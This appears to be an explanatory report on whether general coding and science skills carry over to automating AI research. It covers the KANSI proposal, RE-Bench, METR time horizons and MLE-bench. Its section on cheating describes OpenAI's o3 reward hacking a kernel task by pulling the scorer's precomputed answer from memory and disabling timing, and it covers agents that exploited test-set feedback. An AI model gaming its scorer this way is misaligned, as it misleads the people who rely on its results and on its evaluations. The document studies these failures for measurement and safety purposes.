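# Do General Coding and Science Skills Carry Over to Automating AI Research? The Evidence, and What It Means for a Science AI Barred from Improving AI

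## What it means for general skills to carry over to AI research

Machine-learning research is the work of improving AI models, which involves choosing ideas, writing code, running training experiments and reading the results. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, now do a growing share of this work at the companies that build them. Most of the skills involved, such as programming, statistics and tracking down faults, are ones those companies also want their models to have for customers in medicine or engineering who aren't trying to build AI. This raises the question of whether an AI that can do frontier work in the sciences can also improve AI, even if nobody intended it to.

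Whether general skills carry over to AI research matters most to people who want AI to do science without improving itself. The idea of a powerful AI that does not improve itself comes from a group of short reference entries from the 2010s, many of them by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was among the first to write about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

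### An AI for science that leaves itself alone

The proposal starts from a rule about how much AI to build, which Yudkowsky set out in *Minimality principle* (last edited in 2017). He argued that for the makers of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability), each bit of extra power will bring extra danger. They should therefore use the AGI for one decisive job, preventing the next AGIs from destroying the world a few months later, and choose the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if another plan's physical steps look safer. His example of dangerous thinking is a search for strategies across every possible domain at once. A search within one field is safer, and the AI should need permission to search more widely.

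Thinking about how to become smarter is an obvious candidate for the same treatment. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an entry on a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the alignment material, describes an AI that does without it. The name shortens to KANSI. It covers any case in which people build the first decisively powerful AI out of algorithms they understand, and the AI does not engage in extensive self-modification. Its advantage might come simply from size. The entry imagines something akin to deep learning running on Google's or Amazon's computers, able to crack protein folding and build nanotechnology, while people continuously watch its processes and the problems it is working on. (A specialised tool, AlphaFold, has since cracked much of protein folding. One AI that could do both jobs is a different kind of thing, and it is the kind at issue here.)

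According to Arbital, leaving out self-improvement would make whole classes of safety problems much simpler. One is reflective stability, the question of whether an AI able to rewrite itself would keep its original goals and safeguards. Another is ontology identification, which means finding, in the AI's own picture of the world, the things that people's instructions refer to. A third is keeping particular dangerous abilities limited. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* treats known-algorithm AIs as one type of AI built to carry out bounded orders. The safety problems are simpler for these AIs because their algorithms and internal representations stay mostly known and mostly stable, so what the builders have learned about the system remains true.

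According to the entry, builders of a KANSI system give up whatever capability self-improvement would have brought, and nobody knew how much that was. If it was a lot, a less careful competitor would reach advanced capabilities first. MIRI gave this as one reason not to limit its own research to such designs.

Good intentions would not be enough either. The entry gives the example of humans, who wanted to do arithmetic differently but could not edit the parts of their brains that do it, so they built calculators. Similarly, an AI that could not access its own code, but wanted to think very differently from how it does, might build a better thinker from whatever was available.

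A commenter on the page saw no meaningful difference between "self-modification" and AI systems doing AI design. The commenter argued that researchers already use powerful computational tools to do AI work, that the tools will get better, and that human help will eventually add nothing. Someone defending the proposal replied that a neural network in training "improves itself" in a sense, but people still understand the algorithm. A KANSI project forgoes AI-made improvements that leave important parts of the system very hard to understand. The defender also expected AIs to be much better at designing AI than at helping to control it, but the commenter was not persuaded of that.

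Developments since then support the commenter on the narrower question of what self-improvement would look like. Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that the direct route to runaway progress was automating research and development, and that agents transforming themselves had no natural role in it. This is much closer to what AI companies do now, where models write code and run experiments for the next model rather than rewiring themselves. Machine-learning research is therefore what should be kept out of a science AI.

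Keeping one skill out of a general AI is difficult. Yudkowsky's *Limited AGI* (2017) argues that an AGI has no separate handcrafted modules for thinking about cars and planes. Both abilities come from a more general architecture, so its builders cannot simply set them at different levels. Making the whole AI weaker doesn't solve the problem, because the AI's task has to be decisive. Yudkowsky's later essay *AGI Ruin*, quoted with approval in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, observes that nobody had named a task weak enough to be safe but powerful enough to be decisive.

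### How people make a language model, and what the research consists of

Whether machine-learning research is unfamiliar to a system with general coding and science skills depends on how the system learned. Developers begin by pretraining a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. They have it predict the next fragment of a word in an enormous body of text, and adjust the numbers after each batch to make its predictions slightly better. The text includes textbooks, scientific papers and public code, and a good deal of it is about machine learning.

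Post-training then makes the model useful. Developers show it examples of good answers. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. This method suits programming and mathematics well because a machine can often check the answer. The real process is much messier than these two stages, as Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out, but the division is adequate here. Pretraining gives a model some ability in many areas, and reinforcement learning lets the developer choose which skills to strengthen.

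The training seems to have helped. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around the time the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning and to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The timing suggests that these changes contributed, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from each.

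Research on such models goes in steps. A researcher first chooses one idea to test from among many, such as that a model would learn faster if it saw the hardest examples last. The researcher then implements the idea by changing the training code and sorting the data by difficulty. Running the experiment may take one command, or it may require spreading the work over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Next, the researcher analyzes the results to establish whether any improvement is real or due to luck in a single run. Finally, someone decides whether to scale the idea up, which means using a great deal of computing power to test whether a change that helped a small model also helps a large one.

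Other breakdowns divide the work more finely or slightly differently. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists four activities: coming up with and prioritising ideas, designing experiments (including the coding), running them and analysing the results. Epoch AI lists more than sixty tasks in six categories, with tasks as specific as keeping large clusters of chips working. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses those six categories, under the names decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate, to sort the work of the company's own agents. An agent here is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as a code editor.

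Some steps of AI research look harder to automate than others. The AI researchers interviewed for Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, thought engineering tasks were easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and they expected near-term automation to concentrate on coding. Two years later, OpenAI still described people as setting priorities, judging which results to pursue and deciding what to scale. How much this matters is debatable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that breakthroughs like the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a model with mediocre judgement that can keep working for long stretches could still advance the field.

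Implementing, running and analysing experiments is much the same work in computational biology or climate modelling as in machine learning. Choosing ideas and deciding what to scale depend more on knowledge of the particular field. General scientific skill is therefore likely to carry over more easily to the middle of the research process than to its beginning or end.

### Transfer, and two other ways to get a good score

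Transfer means that a skill a model learns from training on one kind of task also helps it with another kind it wasn't trained on. For example, a model trained on chemistry and ordinary software might also be good at designing AI training experiments.

The definition is simple but hard to apply. Pretraining text contains so much machine learning that any ordinary language model has already learned some of the subject, and code for training a model is still code, so practice at programming is partly practice at AI research. Transfer from debugging a website to debugging a training run is also a much smaller step than transfer from organic chemistry to inventing a new training method, so evidence for the first is only weak evidence for the second.

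When a model does well on machine-learning research, transfer from general ability is only one possible explanation. Its developer may have trained it directly on such work, or the software around the model may largely explain the result. That software includes the scaffold, which gives the model tools, memory and a procedure to follow, and sometimes an evaluator, a program that automatically scores each proposed solution. With a good evaluator, even a model that is usually wrong can make progress by proposing thousands of candidates and keeping the few that work.

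Each explanation leads one to expect different things:

- *Shared general ability.* Scores on AI research should rise and fall with scores in unrelated fields, across models from different companies. A model that leaps ahead in physics and law should leap ahead here too, including on research tasks of a sort that did not exist when its developer trained it.
- *Direct training.* Skill should be patchy. Two models with the same overall capability would differ on AI research according to what their developers drilled, and a model would do well on problems shaped like its training exercises and stumble when the shape changes.
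- *Scaffold or evaluator.* The score should move when the software changes and the model stays put. A weaker model in a well-built scaffold could beat a stronger one in a plain scaffold, and progress would bunch up where a machine can do the scoring and thin out where it cannot.

The cleanest experiment would be to train two models identically, except that one gets no machine-learning material or exercises, and compare them on AI research. Only a handful of companies could afford to do this at frontier scale. Everyone else has to rely on comparisons in which several things change together, because companies usually improve general training, coding practice and the scaffold when they release a new model.

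More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and how much each contributes can vary from step to step. An automatic evaluator also makes reward hacking possible, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring without doing the real task. Such a score is not evidence of research skill. How much each explanation contributes matters for a science AI because a developer can choose not to train it on AI research, or can withhold an evaluator, but can hardly remove its general ability without also losing its ability to do science.

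### Improving a part, helping the researchers, running the whole loop

"AI improves AI" can describe very different amounts of automation. At the low end, an AI optimises one component, such as a kernel, a small, heavily used program that carries out one mathematical operation on an AI chip. People choose the target, a test defines what counts as correct, and the AI's work is scored on how fast the program runs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this sort of agent, whose decisions affect only how efficiently models run, with an automated researcher that could shape how a company trains and tests its next model.

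AI that speeds up human researchers falls between the two. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The natural measure for this kind of AI is uplift, or how much faster or more productive people become by using it, which is easy to overestimate from test scores. Chan and colleagues note that existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering, and that friction in real workplaces can cancel much of the apparent gain.

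The work that AI doesn't speed up also limits the total gain. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If AI does 80% of a researcher's work ten times as fast, the whole job becomes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI does that 80% instantly, the job becomes only 5 times faster, because the remaining fifth takes as long as before. Waiting for computing power can be part of that fifth. The formula also explains why companies are tempted to automate more, since each additional step they automate brings a bigger gain than the one before, as Pistillo and colleagues observe.

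At the far end, AI runs the whole research process without people. For Pistillo and colleagues, that means AI agents do the work, review it and make the decisions, including approving the next large training run. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) through 3 (AI does large chunks under close direction) and 4 (AI leads and people supervise) to 5 (little or no human involvement). Anthropic has applied this scale to its own research and reported that no part it measured was at 5. Pistillo and colleagues warn that averages can mislead, because people may still be involved in most of a company's work while AI leads every task in one line of research.

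Anthropic and OpenAI define "recursive self-improvement" differently. Anthropic uses it for an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) uses it for any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI, so a good coding assistant already qualifies.

KANSI's wording doesn't fit any of this neatly. A faster kernel changes the software an AI runs on, but people can check its output against the old kernel's and understand the system as well as before, so a defender of the proposal would presumably allow it. An AI that never changes its own code but writes most of its successor's training code, at its makers' request, would meet the definition and could still bring about what the definition was meant to prevent.

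## RE-Bench: research-engineering tasks also given to human experts

RE-Bench (short for Research Engineering Benchmark) tests whether an AI can do about a day of machine-learning research on a problem someone else has chosen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities of AI systems, released it in November 2024 with a paper, *RE-Bench*, by Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues. The benchmark has seven open-ended tasks, and METR recruited 61 human experts who made 71 attempts at them, with eight hours per attempt.

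The human attempts make the results much easier to interpret, because a model's score alone doesn't show whether the model is good at research or the test is easy. The experts scored above zero in 82% of their attempts, so people in the field could make progress in a day. Only 24% of the attempts matched or beat METR's reference solutions, so the scores could also distinguish good attempts from mediocre ones.

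### The seven tasks and their scores

Each task starts with instructions, a computer with some GPUs (the chips on which developers train most AI models) and, usually, a solution that works but not very well. The person or agent then tries to improve on it. In most of the tasks they can run the scoring program as often as they like along the way. The tasks are:

- *Optimize LLM Foundry*: make a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it a little further) run faster, without changing what it produces.
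- *Optimize a Kernel*: write a fast GPU program that computes a prefix sum, a running total over a long list of numbers.
- *Fix Embedding*: repair a language model after someone has scrambled the table that turns fragments of words into numbers.
- *Scaling Law Experiment*: use small training runs to predict the best settings for a run much larger than any the rules allow.
- *Restricted Architecture MLM*: build a model that fills in missing words, without division or exponentiation, which standard designs rely on.
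- *Finetune GPT-2 for QA*: use reinforcement learning to make GPT-2, a small model from 2019, good at answering questions.
- *Scaffolding for Rust CodeContests*: write the prompts and scaffold that get GPT-3.5, an older model, to solve competition problems in the programming language Rust.

Some of these tasks are ordinary programming applied to AI. An engineer who speeds up weather simulations would know how to approach the kernel task. Predicting the result of a large training run from small ones requires some knowledge of how language models improve with size, which few people outside the field have. A model with only general coding skill should therefore do better on the kernel task than on the scaling prediction.

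The raw measure differs from task to task. It might be a running time, a model's error or the share of problems solved. To put the tasks on one scale, METR gives the starting solution a score of 0 and the reference solution a score of 1:

normalised score = (raw score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

In the kernel task, the raw score is the logarithm of the running time, so each halving of the time counts equally. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the starting program takes 8 milliseconds and the reference takes 1, a difference of three halvings. A program that takes 4 milliseconds has achieved one of the three and scores 1/3, and one that takes 2 milliseconds scores 2/3. The scale doesn't stop at 1, so a program that beats the reference by taking half a millisecond scores 4/3. Without the logarithm, the first and easiest halving would earn more than half of the credit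 for matching the reference.

### Why the agents won at two hours and lost at thirty-two

An agent may finish a task or get hopelessly stuck within half an hour, so it isn't obvious how it should use eight hours. METR let agents divide a time budget among separate attempts and counted only the best one, a method called best-of-*k* sampling, where *k* is the number of attempts. An eight-hour budget could cover one eight-hour run, four two-hour runs or sixteen half-hour runs.

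For time budgets of up to eight hours, METR used the best score a human expert had reached by that point. For longer budgets, it used the best score from several experts' eight-hour attempts, so a human result at 32 hours is the best of four people's attempts. Nobody spent 32 hours on a task, and one person who did so over several days might have done better or worse.

Taking the best of many attempts favours agents whose scores vary widely. For example, an agent that scores 1 in a tenth of its half-hour runs and 0 in the rest averages only 0.1, but its expected best score is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, with two hours and about 0.81 with eight. A steadier agent that scores 0.3 every time gains nothing from the extra attempts. The method also needs something that can recognise the best attempt, so part of an agent's RE-Bench score is due to the scoring program rather than the model.

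The 2024 results depended heavily on the time allowed per task. With two hours, the best agents, which ran on models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high as the best agent at 32 hours.

Wijk and colleagues' observations suggest why the curves crossed. The agents knew a lot about machine learning and could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person. One wrote a faster kernel than any expert did. An expert might spend much of the first two hours reading unfamiliar code and getting an experiment to run, which produced little at first but helped later. The agents were bad at building on what they had learned and tended to hold on to a mistaken assumption even when the results contradicted it. Extra time mostly gave them more fresh starts,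 which stop helping once an agent has found the best solution it can.

METR's later work also gives some evidence that this weakness was fading even among the models of the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sorted failed runs on a wider set of tasks by cause. In 12 of 31 failures, an agent using a GPT-4 model from 2023 kept repeating an action that didn't work. With o1, a year newer, this happened in 2 of 32 failures. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting too early, though its failures were also on harder tasks.

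### From scores to time horizons

A normalised score of 0.6 on RE-Bench is hard to compare with 70% on another test, and most benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single benchmark had questions simple enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025. To address these problems, METR rated every task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

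Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a software developer a few seconds, such as picking which of four files is a script. Another 97 came from HCAST, a METR collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take between a minute and about 30 hours. The remaining seven came from RE-Bench.

People with the relevant skills attempted most of the tasks, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. Each agent then made about eight attempts at each task. METR marked every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted a curve to the results:

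*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length for a person and *h* is the model's horizon. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the odds of success are (*h*/*t*) to the power β. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 20% chance of success on an eight-hour task and an 80% chance on a half-hour task. Real models aren't far from this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

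The experts in RE-Bench tried to do as well as possible in the time they had, rather than to finish, so METR rated every RE-Bench task at eight hours. An agent succeeds only if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. In early 2025, most agents' partial progress on these tasks therefore scored zero. The benchmark is a small part of the whole collection but made up about half of the tasks that take eight hours or more, so it had little effect on horizon estimates while horizons were short and more as they grew.

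METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a time horizon does not describe how long an AI can work alone. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

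METR's human times also come from workers who were new to the project, though they had about five years' experience on average. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An AI with an eight-hour horizon may therefore replace only an hour or so of work by someone who already knows the code.

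### What the trend suggests about transfer

METR's time-horizon work bears on where research skill comes from. METR used the same simple scaffold for nearly all the longer tasks and didn't tailor prompts to particular ones, so software built around machine-learning tasks can't explain the rise in scores. When METR later moved its tests to a different system, the horizons of the five models it compared changed by about a third at most, while horizons grew about ninety-fold between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A more elaborate scaffold might have had a larger effect than this switch, but the effect would have to be far larger to account for the trend.

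Separating general ability from direct training is harder. Kwa and colleagues found that newer models had made especially large gains over older ones in training machine-learning models, working out what a compiled program does, and solving cybersecurity puzzles. After reading the agents' work, they attributed the gains to better tool use, better reasoning and a greater ability to recover from mistakes, all of which a chemist's AI assistant would also need. This is what one would expect if general skills were carrying over to AI research, and it is probably the best evidence for transfer in METR's early work.

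*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also reports a rule of thumb that each five-point increase on Epoch AI's capabilities index goes with a doubling of the 80% horizon. A model's score on the index therefore predicts its horizon fairly well. But the index includes plenty of coding and mathematics, so the two measures aren't independent.

None of this rules out direct training. Companies have good reason to train their models on automatically scored programming tasks, which may well include optimising AI code. If they all train on similar tasks, their models will improve together, just as they would from shared general ability. Wijk and colleagues also published the RE-Bench tasks along with the agents' and experts' attempts, so a later model could have learned from them. METR keeps most of HCAST private to prevent this. A high RE-Bench score from a 2026 model would therefore be weaker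 evidence of transfer than one from a 2024 model.

### Horizons of more than a day

The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster. In early 2026, METR released a revised collection of 228 tasks, on which horizons for models from 2024 onwards doubled every 89 days. The new tasks account for part of the difference, as the old collection gave a doubling time of 109 days for the same period.

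By then the models were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. The revised collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had completed timed attempts at only five of them, and the times for the rest were estimates. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a margin of error of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

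In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that these horizons double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them. Two years earlier, experts had pulled ahead of models at eight hours, and their lead grew with more time. A 27-hour horizon is more than three times as long as a RE-Bench attempt.

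The speed of the trend is more certain than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's older analysis to allow for errors in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting the people who had tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times could more than double or halve them. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger people, a possibility the analysis could not address.

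METR also tested people working with AI on this kind of task in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, which closely resembles RE-Bench's Foundry task. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. The study was a pilot and had no group working without AI, but it suggests that the rise in horizons reflects an improvement a working researcher would notice, at least on a task like this.

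Agents have made less progress on other optimisation problems. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR's agents found only small further gains on the NanoGPT speedrun, where volunteers had already made a training program more than twenty times faster. The RE-Bench tasks leave much more room for improvement because they start from deliberately mediocre solutions.

### Cheating on the score

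An agent that can read and run its own scoring program can also raise its score by cheating. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its RE-Bench runs but less than 1% of its HCAST runs. The rate was probably higher on RE-Bench because the agent can see exactly how the scoring works.

On a kernel task, o3 wrote a program that searched the scorer's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed for checking, and returned it without computing anything itself. The program also disabled the step that made the timing accurate. Writing it took real knowledge of how Python and GPUs work, but the result is useless to anyone who wanted a faster kernel. o3 does not seem to have misunderstood the task. When METR asked it whether such a solution followed the user's intentions, it said no ten times out of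 ten.

METR has tried to correct for this in its published horizons. According to METR, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff look for more by hand, and several people then review the flagged runs and decide which to re-score. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI that read GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating during METR's pre-release evaluation. METR also rewrote or dropped tasks when it revised its collection, in some cases because they were too easy to cheat on.

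These corrections can still leave a model looking more or less capable than it is. If reviewers miss a cheat, the model's score is too high. If they catch it and count the attempt as a failure, the score may be too low, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. As models get better at both cheating and solving tasks honestly, it becomes harder to know what a score on an automatically graded research task measures.

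### What the tasks leave out

In every RE-Bench task, METR has already decided what is worth improving and how to measure it, decisions that take up a good deal of researchers' time. A person who wants a better language model might conclude that the fine-tuning script is fast enough and that the data is the real problem, but an agent working on the Foundry task can't earn points for reaching that conclusion.

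Most of METR's other early tasks were similarly tidy. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a task involves a novel situation or depends on a resource that can run out. The average score was 3.2 and none was above 8, whereas they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. After adjusting for task length, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower for agents. Agents improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, which suggests that messiness may not be a fixed barrier. But even the messier tasks were fairly tidy, so this doesn't show whether the same is true of real research.

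METR's November 2026 report partly filled the gap. In one new task, models had to design evaluations of AI, which is METR's own line of work. METR's researchers considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They are improving on such hard-to-score tasks, but from a lower level than in coding. Reinforcement learning has probably helped less on these tasks, since no program can check whether an evaluation was worth designing.

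This is mixed evidence for transfer, because models that can do more than a day's worth of checkable programming have not acquired research judgement to match. How much this gap matters in practice is disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal figures that time horizons on real work are far shorter than those METR reports, while METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks for the effects of AI in the company's rate of progress.

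RE-Bench's other large omission is computing power. Its tasks have to fit into eight hours on a few GPUs, so an agent that tries a bad idea loses some minutes and can try another. A frontier training run occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Researchers can't launch sixteen of those and keep the best, so they have to choose one beforehand based on much smaller experiments. The Scaling Law task, the one task in which the agent cannot check its score as it works, imitates that decision on a small scale.

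## MLE-bench: data-science competitions

RE-Bench's seven tasks are a small sample of machine-learning work. MLE-bench, which OpenAI released a month earlier, in October 2024, has 75 tasks. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built it from past competitions on Kaggle, a website where companies and scientists post a dataset and people compete to train the model that makes the best predictions from it. The subjects include whale calls, taxi fares, school essays and chest X-rays. Each competition already had a leaderboard, so OpenAI could compare agents with people without recruiting anyone.

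The MLE-bench team started with Kaggle's 5,673 completed competitions, excluded those organised by users, and hand-picked 75 of the remaining 586 for their relevance to present-day engineering. They judged that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of the 75 in under two hours, excluding model training time, and would need more than ten hours for 15. Many later papers use only the 22 easier ones, a subset called MLE-bench Lite.

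### From a dataset to a medal

In one of the easier competitions, the agent has to build a model that recognises insults in online comments. It gets a description of the task, 3,947 comments labelled by people and 2,235 unlabelled ones. It has up to 24 hours and one GPU. The rules forbid it from judging the unlabelled comments itself, so it has to train a model to do that. It might set aside a fifth of the labelled comments, train a small model on the rest, check the model's answers on the ones it set aside, and then try to improve the results. It then runs its best model on the 2,235 unlabelled comments and saves a file with the probability that each one is an insult. A program checks the file's format but doesn't reveal the score.

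The score in this competition is the AUC, which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen insult above a randomly chosen harmless comment. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists 50 teams for this competition and a gold-medal threshold of 0.833, the score of the team in fifth place. The places that earn medals depend on how many teams entered:

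| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 |
| 250–999 | Top 100 | Top 50 | Top 10, plus one place per 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10, plus one place per 500 teams |

A bronze medal is therefore harder to win in some competitions than in others. An agent must beat about 60% of the teams in the insults competition, but about 90% of the 3,330 teams in a contest to tell icebergs from ships.

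MLE-bench's main measure is the percentage of attempts that win a medal of any colour. A score near 100% would be extraordinary for a person, as only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. The measure is rather coarse. In tests on a subset of the competitions, *MLE-World* (2026) found that 17 of the 31 gold medals came from a single competition, and that one agent won gold twice as often as another but ranked lower on average against the human teams.

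### The first results

The best combination in 2024 was OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold made for Kaggle competitions. It won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. GPT-4o, the next best model, won one in 8.7% with the same scaffold. When Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o with two general-purpose scaffolds instead, the rate fell to 4.4% with one and 0.8% with the other. These scaffolds tended to let the model stop early, sometimes within the first few minutes, although it was told to use the whole day. AIDE kept prompting it for improvements.

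More attempts helped a good deal. With eight tries at each competition, o1-preview won at least one medal in 34.1% of them. A second GPU made little difference to GPT-4o, and the researchers found no attempt to use it in the logs they read.

On average, o1-preview won seven gold medals across the 75 competitions. A person needs five to become a Kaggle Grandmaster, but the comparison favors the agent, which had newer tools than many of its human competitors. For example, entrants in a 2013 contest on whale calls had few of the pretrained models that an agent can now download.

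### The leaderboard since then

The best score on MLE-bench's public leaderboard rose from 36% in mid-September 2025 to 60% by the end of the year. In February 2026, an agent called Disarray reached 77.8%. It combined four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, none of which was specialized for data science.

That figure is hard to compare with the others because Disarray's developers reported that it used feedback from the test set. This means the agent got information about how its work scored on the hidden answers while it could still change that work. The leaderboard's maintainers gave Disarray the mark they use for entries whose developers say they exploited leaked test answers, and later moved it to a separate table. Orze, a competing project, describes it as disqualified.

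The table still had problems after Disarray was removed. Kapso, an agent that scored 50.7%, stopped a run as soon as the grader reported a medal. Famou-Agent led the main table in March 2026 with 64.4%, and its developers said it used only data split off from the training set. But its published code includes only one MLE-bench scoring program, for the insults competition, and that program rated candidates by their test scores. Only 15 of the table's 28 entries came with complete code, so outsiders can't fully check the others.

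Some competitions also leak answers through their files. In one, the agent must predict whether someone who asks strangers online for a free pizza will get one, and the data include the giver's username, if known. An agent that notices this can predict perfectly without learning anything about what makes a request persuasive.

Newer agents have come close to Disarray's score. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes one that reached 70.2% with DeepSeek's V4-Flash model. It won at least one medal in 54 of the 75 competitions over three runs, and did so within four hours in 35 of them. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports 76.0% from a single run with 48 hours per competition, twice the usual time. Orze won medals in 20 of the 22 easier competitions, the same number as Disarray, without showing its agent any test scores.

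### How the agents search for better solutions

AIDE and its successors have a model write many complete programs, test each one and decide which to work on next. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, divided this kind of scaffold into operators and a search policy. An operator is a way of producing a candidate program: the model might draft a new one, repair one that crashed, improve one that works or combine two. The search policy decides which existing candidates to use. They tried three policies:

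- *Greedy search* always works on the candidate with the best score so far. It makes quick progress but can spend the whole day polishing a mediocre design.
- *Tree search* places each candidate under the one it came from, and sometimes returns to a branch it has neglected.
- *Evolutionary search* keeps a fixed number of candidates. The better ones are more likely to become parents, and their offspring replace the worst.

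Tree search picks the branch with the highest value of

*Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*)

where *Q* is the branch's average score, *n* is the number of times the search has visited it, *N* is the number of visits to its parent, and *c* sets how much the search explores. Suppose that *c* is 0.25 and one branch has averaged 0.80 over 20 visits, while another has averaged 0.75 over two. Their values are about 0.90 and 1.06, so the search tries the second branch even though the first has done better. If *c* were zero, it would choose the first.

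Toledo and colleagues ran these searches on MLE-bench Lite, using DeepSeek-R1 throughout. With AIDE's operators, tree and evolutionary search did no better than greedy search. The researchers then wrote new operators that had the model start with simple ideas before complicated ones and showed it only the most relevant earlier attempts. The best combination, the new operators with tree search, raised the medal rate from 39.6% to 47.7%. Most of the gain came from the operators, which added almost six points even with greedy search. *FML-bench* (2026) also found little benefit from elaborate search, with a simple greedy agent nearly matching the best tree search on 18 machine-learning research tasks.

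The computing environment mattered even more. AIDE with o1-preview rose from 35.2% to 45.9% on the easier competitions when Toledo and colleagues ran it in their own environment, which had a much faster GPU. Someone comparing only the two scores might easily have credited the gain to a better agent.

Agents also lost medals by choosing the wrong candidate to submit. While searching, an agent can only estimate a candidate's score from data it has set aside, so the candidate that looks best may have scored well by chance. If the agents had submitted whichever of their candidates did best on the test set, their medal rates would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher. This suggests roughly how much test-set feedback could raise medal rates. For comparison, Disarray led the top entry in the main table by 13 points in March 2026.

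*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this problem to how agents scored their own work. The agents compared candidates on different samples of the data, and bugs in their scoring code sometimes produced perfect scores. When a separate program scored every candidate on the same hidden data, the agent kept improving for three days, whereas an agent that scored itself stopped improving after the first day.

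### What a better model adds

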